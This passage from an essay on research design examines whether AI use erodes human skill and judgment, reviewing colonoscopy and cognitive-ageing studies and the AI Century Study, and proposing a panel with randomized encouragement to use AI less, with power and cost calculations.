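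A study at a Japanese hospital took place in conditions closer to the Polish ones. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 patients over three years in which half of the examination rooms had AI. In rooms without it, detection did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but every doctor in the study used AI at some point, so it can't show whether they would have improved more without it.

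*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. It seems more likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the researchers' matching. For distraction to explain the difference, doctors using AI would have had to miss over half of the cancers.

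Together, these studies make a large and permanent loss of detection skill unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss is still possible while doctors alternate between working with and without AI.

### Technology use and ageing

Research on older adults seems to point the other way. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, tested the "digital dementia" hypothesis, that a lifetime of technology use harms cognition, against the "technological reserve" hypothesis, that it encourages behaviour that preserves cognition. According to the journal column *Pandora's box*, they found 136 suitable papers on people over 50 and could pool 57, covering 411,430 adults. People who used computers, phones and other digital technology had less cognitive impairment and declined more slowly. The medical reference service epocrates gives a hazard ratio of 0.74 for decline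 over time, meaning that users' rate of decline was about 26% lower at any given point. The association remained after adjusting for income, health and education-related factors.

Much of it could still arise because healthier people use technology more. Early cognitive decline may make people less likely to use technology, as Scientific American notes. Suppose that computers have no effect on anyone's risk of dementia, and that 200 of 1,000 people aged 70 have an undiagnosed early brain disease. Of these 200, 40% use a computer and half will have dementia within six years. Of the other 800, 80% use a computer and 5% will have dementia within six years.

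Of the 720 computer users, 72 develop dementia (10%), compared with 68 of the 280 non-users (24%). Computer use appears to cut the risk by more than half. Adjusting for income or diagnosed illness wouldn't remove the difference, because the disease is not in anyone's records. Adjusting for memory scores at the start would help, as would excluding people diagnosed in the first few years, who were probably already ill.

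Cause and effect are also hard to separate in studies that record when people start or stop using technology. In *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, people who stopped shopping online had faster memory decline. Stopping might deprive someone of useful mental exercise, but a person whose memory is already failing may also stop because she can no longer manage the passwords.

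Even if technology does protect older people, GPS users and endoscopists could still lose skill. Learning to use a computer at 65 takes much more mental effort than following GPS instructions. The outcomes also differ. A woman whose active online life helped her keep her memory and reasoning into old age could still be unable to find her way across town without her phone.

### From one skill to general judgment

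Narrow tests have an advantage for a panel study. A pathologist can confirm an adenoma under a microscope, and the definition of an adenoma does not change with doctors' opinions of AI.

But neither study tested independent judgment. Drawing a map of a maze requires spatial memory, and spotting a small growth on a screen requires visual attention. An endoscopist exercises judgment when she decides whether a growth needs removing or whether the software has marked a harmless fold. Van de Sande and colleagues think doctors may have become better at those decisions while finding fewer adenomas, an improvement the detection rate would not measure.

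The detection rate also depends on both doctors' skill and how carefully they usually look. Researchers could separate these by asking the same doctors to find growths in recorded colonoscopies where the growths have already been identified. If the doctors did as well as before on the recordings but found fewer adenomas in similar patients, the problem would be attention in daily work, and reminders or a lighter schedule might fix it. If they did worse on both, they would probably need practice.

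Changes in one skill don't reliably predict changes in another. Senior patent lawyers did better at unassisted review after three months with AI, while experienced endoscopists may have become worse at unassisted detection. To conclude that AI had weakened people's judgment in general, researchers would need to see declines on several reasoning tasks, including some with unfamiliar material. The broad cognitive tests used in ageing research might not detect the loss of a specific skill, such as a lawyer's ability to find flaws in a contract.

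## Planning a cohort when almost everyone uses AI: the AI Century Study and a worked design

Researchers studying GPS and colonoscopy could find people who hardly used the tool, or go back to results from before it arrived. Both will be harder in a long study of AI that starts now, because many adults already use AI and children are growing up with it. We can still learn a lot from such a study, but researchers will have to create some of the differences in AI use themselves.

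### The AI Century Study

In March 2026 the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit research organization, announced a study it intends to run for 100 years. According to *AIR Launches the AI Century Study*, the study will follow American children who grow up with AI, and their families, to examine how AI shapes their learning, health, work and civic life. The project page, *The AI Century Study*, describes the study as non-experimental, so AIR will observe how families use AI without trying to change it.

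| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | "AI-native" children and their families across the United States | How many, and how old the children will be |
| Data | Surveys, interviews, and education, employment and health records | Which questionnaires and tests, and whether anyone will do tasks without AI |
| Timing | Repeated collection at regular intervals | How long the intervals will be |
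| AI use | How people encounter and use AI | Whether AIR will log use or ask about it |
| Money | AIR's own investment, with outside partners later | Who the partners will be |

Some of these gaps are normal at this stage. The American Institutes for Research (AIR) listed study design and finding co-funders among the duties in its advertisement for a *Project Director, AI Century Study*. In October 2026 it announced that Gaya Dowling, who had led the ABCD Study since 2015, would lead the project. The most important open question is whether the children will do any tasks without AI. If AIR relies on surveys and school records, a good grade in 2035 may partly reflect the quality of the student's chatbot.

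The study's main strength is that it starts early. A panel of adults can miss a loss that happened before the panel began, but AIR could test children before they start using AI themselves. Old data can also become useful in ways nobody planned. AIR began following high-school students for Project Talent in 1960, and researchers still use the data to study dementia.

But a study that only observes will have trouble establishing causes. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) shows the problem within a single course on mathematical proofs. The researchers randomly gave some students earlier access to two AI tools. Those students got higher homework scores, but did not do reliably better or worse on an exam without AI. Later, when all the students could use the tools freely, those who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. Less confident students also used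 the tools more. An observational study would have had only the later result, and researchers might have concluded from it that the chatbot lowered exam scores.

AIR will also lack a clean comparison group. A child who never uses AI in 2035 will probably have unusual parents, an unusual school or no reliable internet connection, any of which could affect her reasoning. She will still be surrounded by AI users. Her teachers may plan lessons with AI and her classmates may get their answers from it, so studying her can't show how children would develop in a world without AI.

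Adults haven't reached this point yet. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 38,375 American adults in which 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Researchers can therefore still find heavy and light users who do nearly the same job, although there may be a reason one took up AI and the other did not.

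### Age, year and generation

AIR could compare its children with an earlier generation, such as the ABCD participants, who were 9 or 10 before ChatGPT existed. However, researchers can't fully separate the effect of belonging to a generation from the effects of growing older and of living through particular years. Bell (2019), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, gives the reason as an identity:

age = year − birth year

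Any two of these numbers determine the third, so one can't change while the other two stay constant. Suppose researchers give a reasoning test to two groups, ten years apart, and get these average scores.

| | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1996 | 70 (age 30) | 68 (age 40) |
| Born in 2006 | 70 (age 20) | 68 (age 30) |

Something about the decade, perhaps AI, may have lowered everyone's score by two points, but at least two other explanations fit all four scores exactly.

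| Explanation | Being ten years older | Living ten years later | Being born ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decade lowered scores | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| People decline with age, and the younger generation is weaker | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| People improve with age, the younger generation is stronger, and the decade did more harm | +2 | −4 | +2 |

In the last explanation, each person gains two points from ageing and loses four from the effects of the decade, for a net loss of two. In 2026 the younger group is two points behind because of its age and two points ahead because of its generation, so the groups tie. The harm from AI could therefore be zero or twice as large as it appeared.

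There are infinitely many such explanations. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general rule. We can add any number s to the yearly effects of age and birth year and subtract it from the yearly effect of the calendar, and the predicted scores stay the same, because

s × age − s × year + s × birth year = 0

Following the same people doesn't help, since everyone gets a year older every year. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, Julia Rohrer stresses that the problem remains in longitudinal studies of several generations, however many people they include. In the LIFE Newsletter (2025), she writes that the problem is as fundamental as it was 150 years ago, but that researchers now understand it better.

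Only the straight-line trends are impossible to separate. If scores at every age fell sharply in a single year and then stayed low, neither steady ageing nor a steady difference between generations could explain it. But the main worry about AI is a slow decline, which would look much like a straight line.

For straight-line trends, researchers have to add an explicit assumption. The sociologists Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship developed a way to do this by setting bounds on the effects. In the example, the effects of age and the decade must add up to −2, because each person's score fell by two points. The effects of the decade and generation must also add up to −2, because people aged 30 scored two points lower in 2036 than in 2026. If older studies suggest that ageing changes scores by no more than one point per decade at these ages, the decade's effect must be between −3 and −1, and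 the generation's between −1 and +1. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) uses such bounds on three national surveys, partly because a common statistical model can push the estimated generation trend towards zero.

Even a firm result would show only the combined effect of everything that changed over the decade, including recessions and changes in schooling. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers can compare heavy and lighter users of the same age in the same year, who were therefore born at about the same time. The panel below relies on this comparison, so it can't show whether one generation thinks better than another.

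### A panel of 14,000 adults

This design would follow 14,000 employed Americans aged 25 to 54 for five years. About 5,000 would be heavy users, 7,500 would be lighter but regular users, and 1,500 would use AI rarely or never.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | Researchers screen people and record three months of AI use |
| 0, 6 and 12 | Waves 1 to 3, with no attempt to change anyone's AI use |
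| 12 to 18 | Researchers encourage randomly chosen participants to use AI less or differently |
| 18 and 24 | Waves 4 and 5, at the end of the encouragement and six months later |
| 36, 48 and 60 | Waves 6 to 8 |

Heavy users, who hand AI a substantial task on most working days, are uncommon. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said that AI saved them at least eight hours a week. If heavy users are about as common, researchers would have to screen about 56,000 workers to find 5,000 of them, or 111,000 if half of those they found declined to join. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by writing to randomly selected addresses, and its cumulative response rate is about 3%. At that rate, finding enough heavy users would mean writing to millions of homes, so screening the members of several existing panels would be more practical.

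Heavy users would make up 40% of the regular users in this panel, compared with roughly 20% of those in Lazer's survey. Weighting the groups back to their true shares, as Pew does, makes the estimate less precise. Matching the precision of a sample with the right proportions would take about 17% more people.

Researchers should not draw conclusions about change before the third wave, because they first need to establish each person's usual level. Running three waves before the encouragement also makes the later experiment more precise, and people who dislike the tests can drop out before random assignment.

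All eight waves would repeat a core set of questions word for word, including the need for cognition items, McLain's 13 items on ambiguity, and questions on felt autonomy and competence. None would mention a technology, so tests of invariance would have stable items. At the first wave, people would also list the decisions and skills they want to keep for themselves. Each wave would include a simple reaction-time test as a negative control and record changes in job, workload, sleep and health, which could affect both AI use and judgment.

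Questions about AI itself need updating, or they will soon describe products that nobody uses. Whenever researchers changed a question, they would use both the old and new wordings for one wave. Each person would answer a rotating third of the AI questions at each wave, so that every question comes up regularly without making the survey too long.

The most important hour of each wave would be spent on unassisted tasks. Participants would weigh conflicting documents, look for errors planted in a report, and solve a problem in a field they don't know. They would work in a locked browser under remote supervision, except for a random tenth, who would do the same tasks in a test centre as a check on cheating. Supervision is valuable even where researchers can't run an experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of answers on a commercial learning platform, and used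 differences in supervision and in how easily AI could solve each problem to estimate how AI had affected students' learning.

Participants would also do one task with an AI assistant, because rejecting wrong advice is part of independent judgment. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) suggests using a fixed model for such comparisons, so that improvements in AI aren't mistaken for improvements in people. The researchers could store a copy of an open-weight model, which no company could update or withdraw. That model would seem dated by the fifth year, so a random half of the participants should also use a current one.

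Participants' own computers would count the tasks participants delegate to AI outside the tests. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* recommends recording what people repeatedly do with AI, such as whether they still define the problem themselves and write the first version. Participants could report this in short diaries.

About 700 newcomers would join each year to replace some of the people who leave. Comparing them with returning participants would reveal practice effects, though researchers would still have to account for who left. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025) proposed a panel that distinguishes people who answer every wave, some waves, or only one. The panel designed here should record the same distinction and report results for each group separately.

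### Encouraging people to use AI less

This design would describe change carefully, but heavy users might still differ from lighter users in ways nobody recorded. Researchers could address this by randomly choosing which participants to encourage to use AI less, which is more realistic than a ban. This approach also suits a population that already uses AI, because experiments that introduce people to AI become harder as non-users disappear, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

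At month 12, half of the remaining regular users would get a weekly reminder, help in choosing tasks to do themselves, and a payment for cutting their delegated tasks by at least half. Some would ignore the encouragement, and some people without it would cut back anyway. Researchers therefore divide the difference in outcome by the difference in use:

effect of cutting back = (average score with encouragement − average score without) / (share who cut back with encouragement − share who cut back without)

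Suppose 55% of encouraged people cut back, compared with 15% of the others, and the encouraged group scores 0.04 standard deviations higher. The estimated effect of cutting back is 0.04 divided by 0.40, the difference in the share who cut back, or 0.10 standard deviations. The division works because random assignment puts the same kinds of people in both groups. About 15% would cut back with or without encouragement and 45% would not cut back either way, so the whole difference in scores comes from the other 40%, who cut back only if encouraged.

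*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, used the same approach but randomized access to an AI assistant instead of encouragement. Comparing agents by how much they chose to use the assistant could have been misleading, because those with better customer ratings may have been less likely to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both the overall difference and the effect on people who comply. Here, an employer considering reminders for all staff would need the overall difference (0.04), while a worker deciding whether to cut back would care more about the effect on people who comply (0.10).

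The estimate depends on several assumptions besides random assignment, including that the encouragement changes use and that researchers measure the change correctly. If people report a 40-point change when the true change is 20 points, the formula gives an effect of 0.10 instead of 0.20. The panel should therefore measure the change with logs rather than self-reports.

The encouragement must also affect scores only by changing AI use, which is the hardest assumption to defend. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks did not differ reliably from the control group in reported competence or autonomy when the trial ended. Two weeks later, they reported more of both, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Time away from AI may have caused this, but they might also have felt more capable because they had done something difficult and earned up to $80 for it, while the control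 group could earn only $5.71.

Small violations matter because the formula magnifies them. If encouraged people guess the study's purpose and try harder on the test, adding 0.02 standard deviations to their average, the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Researchers could reduce this risk by giving the other group equally frequent messages and equal payments for an unrelated habit, such as taking regular breaks.

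The formula also assumes that encouraging people to use AI less doesn't lead any of them to use it more, and that participants don't influence each other. If several colleagues are in the panel, one who cuts back may pass work to another who doesn't. Researchers could assign everyone in a workplace to the same group, but they would then need more participants.

Even if all of this holds, the result applies only to people whom encouragement can persuade. The experiment would not measure the effect on workers who would never give up their assistants, and they could be the ones whom the assistants have changed most.

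### Encouraging people to try first

Many people have good reasons to keep using AI, so it would be useful to know whether they could use it better. Researchers could randomly choose half of the regular users and encourage them to attempt each task before asking for help. This choice would be independent of who is encouraged to use AI less, so a quarter of the participants would get both kinds of encouragement, a quarter neither, and half only one. Researchers could test each kind on the full sample, provided that one doesn't change the effect of the other.

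Examining the evidence before seeing an AI's answer may not help people judge claims later without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. In one group the AI gave its answer first, and in another people started with the evidence. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct answer were about 21% lower than the answer-first group's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For example, if the answer-first group had judged 70% of claims correctly, the evidence-first group would have judged about 65% correctly. However, the AI's answers were always correct, so people had no chance to learn from catching its mistakes.

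People who try first may also discover that they don't need AI and start using it less. If researchers divided the gain in scores only by the rise in first attempts, they would credit trying first with a benefit that partly came from using AI less. With two random assignments, they can estimate both effects, as long as the two kinds of encouragement change first attempts and AI use in different proportions.

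### How many people the experiment needs

Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations takes a large experiment, because encouragement changes the behaviour of only a minority of participants. If it shifts use by 40 percentage points, the two groups differ by 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 standard deviations.

With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. (This is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) So

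n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.04)² = 9,800 people per group

Adjusting for an earlier score on the same test reduces this number, because the earlier score explains part of why people differ. If the earlier and later scores correlate .70, the earlier score accounts for .70², or 49%, of the variation in later scores. That leaves 51%, so researchers need 9,800 × 0.51, or about 5,000 people per group. The table shows how strongly the required sample size depends on the shift in use.

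| Shift in use | Overall difference | People per group | With a baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.02 | 39,200 | 20,000 |
| 40 points | 0.04 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 60 points | 0.06 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 80 points | 0.08 | 2,500 | 1,200 |

If the shift is half as large, the required sample is four times as large. Zhao and colleagues show that a large shift is possible for a short time, since at least 214 of the 306 people assigned to two weeks without AI used none. But all of them had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and the researchers had screened 7,900 people to find their 625 participants. A shift of 40 points over six months in a broader group is an optimistic assumption, which a pilot study should test first.

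Using each person's average score from the three waves before the encouragement reduces the sample needed. If scores at any two waves correlate .70, that average correlates about .78 with the next score, which cuts the requirement to about 3,800 people per group. If a fifth of the 12,500 regular users leave in the first year, researchers can assign 5,000 to each group and still have enough after losing nearly a quarter of them.

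Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend also adjusting for an AI model's predictions of how each participant will respond. If the predictions are useless, the estimate stays about the same. In this panel, they would help only if they contained information about participants' responses that three earlier test scores did not.

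With only perhaps 1,600 heavy users completing the experiment on each side, the smallest effect the panel could reliably detect among them would be about 0.15 standard deviations. It could detect an effect as large as the senior patent lawyers' gain of 0.45, but it could miss a small loss.

### Cost, consent and company data

Paying 14,000 people $150 at each of eight waves would cost $16.8 million. Paying 5,000 people $40 a week for six months, the rate in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, would add $5.2 million. Staff, software, screening and test centres would bring the total well above $22 million. The ABCD Study cost far more, at $500 million or about $42,000 per participant, but it also tracks brain development and collects biological samples.

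The payments have to be similar in both groups. Before the final survey, Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI and 26% of the control group, who had much less money at stake. Losing participants unequally can make the groups no longer comparable, despite random assignment.

Asking people to use AI less could harm them. A freelancer might lose clients if she works more slowly, and a man with dyslexia may depend on AI to write to his doctor. Participants should be able to exempt any task and to stop without losing their pay for taking the tests. Researchers should also explain the study's general purpose honestly, even though people who know it may try harder on the tests. The AI Century Study could follow young children into old age, and their parents will have to consent for them. Once the children are old enough to understand, they should get a real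 choice about whether to stay in the study and what happens to their stored data.

Before the first wave, researchers should publish their definition of heavy use, their main outcome and their analysis plan. If they test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result even when there are no real effects (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But nobody can specify in 2026 how to analyse AI use in 2031, so researchers should register the details of each wave before they see its data. They can change the plan later if they report the change. Zhao and colleagues replaced their planned comparison of first and last surveys with a model that used all the surveys. They disclosed the change and checked that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar results.

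AI companies have an interest in the results. OpenAI helped pay the participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, who state that it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. AIR promises to protect its independence and be open about its funding, but it may accept money from the private sector. The adult panel should be able to run entirely on records that participants provide themselves, with company data as an occasional check, because disclosure doesn't secure access to that data.

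Company records are also an imperfect standard. Bick and colleagues argue that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities shared by many occupations. For example, a log might show that someone asked for a summary, but not whether she was a lawyer avoiding reading a contract or a nurse checking her own notes.

### The case for many short experiments

For $22 million, researchers could instead run nearly 90 experiments at $250,000 each and get results within months, while the AI models they tested were still in use. By the end of the panel's fifth year, people might be using AI in ways that its first waves hardly covered.

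Short experiments are also better than a five-year panel at finding out which kinds of use matter, because they can test and improve an idea more quickly. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the chatbot without warning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (August 2026), a preregistered experiment, also used fraction problems but told people beforehand that they would take the test alone. It compared practice without AI, practice with AI, and three versions of practice with AI that added feedback on people's own thinking, a reward, or both. The feedback reduced how much people left to the assistant.

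Long-term evidence doesn't always require a new cohort either. The learning-platform study used existing records to cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Schools, hospitals and professional examiners have similar records of supervised work, although these seldom show how much each person used AI.

The main argument for the panel is that short experiments can't show whether small losses add up. Suppose a day of heavy AI use lowers someone's skill by 0.001 standard deviations. If the loss is permanent, 250 working days will lower it by 0.25. If half of any loss disappears overnight, the total will never exceed 0.002. A one-day experiment would look the same in both cases, and it would need about 16 million people per group to detect the loss. Riva and colleagues note in their review that effects measured immediately after AI is withdrawn may not reflect durable change. They call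 for long workplace studies to find out whether gains last, fade or reverse.

The better plan is to start with the short experiments, which can identify tasks that respond to AI use and ways of using AI that seem to protect people's skills. A six-month pilot can then measure how far encouragement shifts logged use. If the shift is about 40 points, the panel is worth its cost, and its members could also join later short experiments that draw on years of their records. If the shift is only 20 points, a panel with a single baseline test would need about 20,000 people per group, and the money would be better spent on more experiments lasting several months.
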